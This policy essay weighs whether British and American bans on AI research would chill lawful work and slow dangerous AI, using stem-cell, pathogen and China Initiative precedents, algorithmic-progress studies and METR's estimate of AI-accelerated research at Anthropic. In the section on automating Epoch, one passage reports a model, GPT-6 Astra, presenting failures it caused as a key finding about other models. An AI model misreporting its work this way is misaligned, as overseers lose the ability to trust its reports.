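American stem-cell research recovered because scientists found other lawful sources of money. Their experience helps predict what would happen if public funders became nervous about lawful AI research. Well-known universities would probably find other money fairly soon, while less wealthy ones might not. The recovery is a poor guide to the effects of a criminal ban, because private funding would not make pursuing an accelerant legal.

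Complying with restrictions should cost less in AI research than in research on dangerous germs, because computers can record experiments automatically and the work doesn't require physical containment. But the laws on dangerous germs applied to a limited number of registered laboratories, which had safety officers who could explain the rules. A broad AI law would also apply to students, hobbyists and small companies that have nobody to explain it to them.

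The China Initiative is probably the best guide to how a ban on accelerants might frighten researchers, because it concerned ordinary academic work and frightened computer scientists as well as biologists. Some of that fear was specific to people of Chinese origin, who saw prosecutors and strangers treating them as disloyal. Such a ban would not single out an ethnic group, but it could worry a larger share of researchers, because almost every AI researcher tries to make some model better, while most scientists have no Chinese collaborators to give up.

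Paper counts are also a worse measure in AI, since companies do much of the most important work and often don't publish it. Rapid growth in the field could hide losses, just as new funding increased the number of anthrax papers while each one cost more to produce. So even if AI research grew after a ban, the ban could still have deterred some researchers.

The measured effects range from 2% fewer papers after the NIH investigations to a shortfall of more than half in stem-cell research. These figures describe different things, so no number in that range is a responsible estimate for the British or American bill.

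### Evidence that would settle the size

The cheapest useful study would be a randomised survey before any law passed. Researchers would read about a lawful project near the boundary, such as the hospital's scan reader, and be randomly shown ControlAI's wording, a version with a research exemption, or a licensing rule. They would then say whether they would go ahead with the project. If 60% would go ahead under one version and 50% under another, a survey with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

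The survey should include university lawyers and research managers, because they can stop a project that the scientist would have continued. The survey would probably exaggerate the deterrent effect, since people say they will take drastic steps more often than they take them. Researchers could measure the exaggeration by following the same people for two years after a law passed.

Once a law was in force, researchers could compare lawful projects close to the ban with ones far from it, both in Britain and in similar countries without a ban. For example, they could check whether British work on agents that improve small medical models fell relative to British work on databases, and whether the same happened in Canada. Lawyers would first have to decide which projects were legal, without knowing which had gone ahead. Otherwise, researchers would count the loss of work that Parliament meant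 to forbid as a chilling effect.

The comparison would be much stronger if ministers added accelerants to the list in different years, because a pandemic or an election could not easily explain a lasting decline in lawful research that began with each addition. Companies would have to let researchers see confidential records of experiments and computing, since published papers would miss most of their work.

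Projects that never start are the hardest to observe. Public funders could partly solve this by asking universities to keep a confidential record of every AI project that they or their scientists drop on legal grounds, with a short description and the reason. The records would need to begin a year or two before a ban took effect, because without earlier figures nobody could tell how many projects the ban had stopped.

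## Would restricting research slow dangerous AI?

A ban might be worth the loss of some lawful research if it delayed superintelligence by ten years, but not if the delay were ten weeks. The length of the delay would depend on where progress in AI comes from and on whether someone else would do the banned research anyway.

### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach a given performance. They train one model with an old method and another with a new method until both reach the same test score. If the old method takes 8 × 10^20 operations and the new one takes 2 × 10^20, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 4. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the same rate of progress as MIRI's drafters, with the required computation falling by a factor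 of three each year.

That rate makes it possible to express the effect of a ban in years. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^25 operations today, and a secret group can manage only 10^23 without anyone noticing. The group has to wait until better methods have cut the requirement 100-fold:

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

If a ban slowed research to a quarter of its pace, the group would wait about 17 years. If automated research doubled the pace instead, the wait would be about two years.

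### Would limits on computers be enough?

Scher cites a study by Barnett, who works at MIRI, for the claim that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. For each, he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Then he checked how many would have been possible under various limits.

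About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if no researcher could have used more computation than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took hardly any computation. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which a team can check without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

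Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as laws. This is the best evidence for restricting research separately, but it has gaps, because he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and many of the later tests on large models. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount used was also growing about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues until 2028, a typical one will take 10^24 operations, and the typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A limit that would have slowed progress only a little in 2020 could therefore slow it much more in 2028, although researchers would also learn to use less computation.

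Barnett's count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each innovation contributed. Earlier researchers had estimated that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without individual improvements from that period. Most gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

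Two changes that help large models more than small ones seem to explain most of the rest. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design for processing language. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. At the scale of large models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to an early transformer was worth 352-fold. The other change was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, which was worth another 3.7-fold. Together the two changes gave a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold. Because such gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms:

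log(1,309) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

On this measure, two changes produced 88% of the progress. Eleven years of better methods might have brought only a 20-fold gain for someone training a very small model with 10^16 operations.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing might slow algorithmic progress substantially, because the best ideas improve small models less and small experiments may not reveal which ideas are best. For example, the researchers who proposed an earlier version of the training-data rule in 2020 recommended too little data, partly because their test models were small. Under a strict limit on computing, that mistake might have lasted much longer.

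The largest transformer in these tests had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. The study also ends in 2023 and excludes reasoning models. Still, the study changes what Barnett's count implies. The inventors of the transformer needed only one machine with eight chips, so a limit on computing would not have stopped them, but it would have greatly reduced their invention's effect. A research ban would add most to such a limit if it covered the next invention as important as the transformer, but reviewers would have to recognise that invention before anybody had tried it in a large model. Banning the many small refinements would achieve much less while affecting far more people.

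### How much of the research AI already does

Neither study covers research done by AI, which the British draft targets and which changed the most in 2026. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

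Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included.

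METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that is right and Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0. A perfectly effective ban on AI assistance would then reduce the pace to roughly 1.2 times the old one, a cut of 40%. Using the lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, the cut would be about 23%. Either cut would slow development considerably but would not come close to halting it. A ban would have a larger effect if AI's contribution kept growing, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding back further acceleration.

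Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published figures cover only well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade, and Anthropic's models are near the maximum score on many of the tests. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

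Another possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, and that reasoning models were improving about two to three times as fast as other models. But METR's baseline period already included about a year of reasoning models, so these models probably explain only part of the later acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models that METR saw do not fit that pattern.

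Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its progress have been cautious for a company preparing to sell shares. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private report. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, defined as a doubling that it could plausibly attribute to AI.

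### How much faster the researchers are

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI has sped up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the argument. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose that half of progress used to come from more computation and half from better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

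(2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 3

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up in methods and estimates that it would take four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

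Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to support her estimate, but people judge their own speed-up poorly. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and coarse questions. The amount of code produced is no more reliable as a measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that the researchers must still be more than twice as productive, provided that the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

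If Cotra is roughly right, companies would struggle to get around a ban on automated research by hiring. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by recruiting any number of people, since ten people don't do ten times the work of one. But her square-root rule implies that a ban on research alone would have a limited effect. If penalties cut the labour to a tenth and left the computers untouched, progress in methods would fall only to about a third of its old rate.

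Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps extra labour from helping. He thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later, especially if the best new methods work only in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

### Models that fail at research but speed it up

Epoch AI's tests seem at first to contradict METR's findings. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index.

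*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The models Epoch AI tested generally did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that needed judgement. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that job.

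Such a model would be very bad at directing research, but it can still save a great deal of time for a person who catches its mistakes, so both results can be true. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" there.

Most of the acceleration that METR measured apparently came from people working with AI, which the British draft allows as long as a person specifies or approves each stage. A ban on material autonomy might therefore leave most of the current speed-up in place and mainly limit future acceleration. The American bill, which would remove the models themselves, would slow Anthropic sooner. But it depends on tests of what models can do, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are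 improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Research that moves abroad

A national ban slows AI research worldwide only to the extent that work stops rather than moving abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain does 5% of the research that matters and 60% of that moves abroad after a ban. The world then loses 2% of its research. If the United States does 60% and a third of that moves, the world loses 40%. A British ban would therefore have to work through diplomacy, as Sobel intends, while an American one could slow progress by itself for a while.

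People who expect foreign rivals to catch up often cite China's DeepSeek. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that was no more capable. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is roughly right, better methods can make up for a good deal of missing hardware. Barnett expects American export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in China.

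The same case contains an argument for a ban. Only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and he thinks even this share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek relied heavily on methods that others had published. If American laboratories and universities had stopped developing and publishing such methods, DeepSeek would have had to find many more of them itself. Its chief executive has also complained that the company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money, so hardware still holds it back.

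### Hidden experiments and rediscovery

Inspectors are very unlikely to find every group that works on eight chips, but a hidden group would also struggle to tell how important its discoveries are. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that major ideas can look modest in small experiments, the group would have to test many candidates in large models, which takes a data centre. The exceptions are a group content to use its method on a small scale and one whose government secretly provides the data centre.

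A ban would also make open research more secretive, though the leading laboratories already publish little. Anthropic said it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, its rivals have not yet found everything it knows, and stopping research at one leading laboratory would deprive the others of useful information.

Other researchers might still discover a restricted result later. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals-intelligence agency, devised the encryption method now called RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT invented it independently in 1977. Secrecy delayed the method's spread by four years, in a field with very few people. AI has far more researchers, and they read the same papers and work on the same problems, so the delay could easily be only months.

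A ban would reduce the number of people looking. If ten groups each have a 10% chance a year of finding some method, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If only one group remains, the chance of a discovery is 10% a year, or about 41% over five years. So a ban that stops nine groups out of ten can delay a discovery considerably without preventing it. These figures hold only if the remaining group gets no better at searching. With capable AI agents, it might search as widely as the other nine did together.

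Supporters of a ban reply that they need to stop only a few organisations. A handful of laboratories lead the field, the people who can do this work are few enough to track, and any of them might become a whistleblower. METR's assessment partly supports this reply, because a very small team could estimate how fast a leading laboratory was moving. However, Anthropic had invited that team in, and a laboratory breaking the law would not invite outsiders. METR also found that AI still needs skilled people for the most important work, so a secret project would, for now, have staff who could talk, although that protection will weaken as the agents improve.

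### Research that is both important and visible

The evidence suggests that the most important research is not always the easiest to see. The table's first three estimates of importance come from Gundlach and colleagues and cover progress up to 2023. The last follows from METR's central estimates for Anthropic.

| Kind of research | Importance | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| New designs for general models | Very high: the transformer alone gave 72% of the gains | Low: eight chips were enough to develop it |
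| Rules for scaling models up | Moderate: a 3.7-fold gain | Fairly high: researchers need many training runs or large ones |
| Small refinements to training | Low: less than tenfold altogether | Low |
| AI work on a leading laboratory's general models | High: perhaps 40% of the current pace | High for an inspector who can read the laboratory's logs |

AI work on general models at the leading laboratories is the only kind that is both important to the development of dangerous AI and easy to monitor, since it uses a lot of computing, leaves records and happens in few places. New designs matter at least as much, but a government would do better to look for them when a company first uses one in a large training run than to search every university. Small refinements are a poor target, although MIRI's companion treaty would restrict them all.

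### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to randomly assign some research teams to work without AI agents for two months, then compare the compute-equivalent gains of the methods that each group found. If the teams without agents achieved a third of the gains of the other teams, a ban on automated research would clearly slow that laboratory. If they achieved nearly the same gains, METR's attribution to AI would look wrong. Companies would resist losing the time, but a government could make such a trial a condition of a licence. An easier but weaker test would use Anthropic's 14-day wait, comparing progress just before and just after researchers get access to each new model.

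METR could also repeat its assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the full evidence going to governments. Outside the companies, researchers can watch public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's *Notes* include an attempt to separate human contributions to that contest from those of AI agents.

To find out whether limits on computing would be enough, researchers would need to train models at several sizes, up to very large ones, with the best methods of 2020 and of 2026. If the newer methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 10 in small models and 1,000 in large ones, limits on computing would achieve most of the slowdown, and a separate ban on research would add little. If the reduction is about the same at every size, small hidden projects are a much bigger worry.

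The laboratories also hold the best evidence on rediscovery. Each could give a trusted outsider the dates of its main unpublished discoveries, and the outsider could compare them to see how long the others took to make the same discoveries. If the typical gap were three months, a ban in one country would cause almost no delay, but if it were three years, an American ban might be worth having even if other countries refused to copy it.
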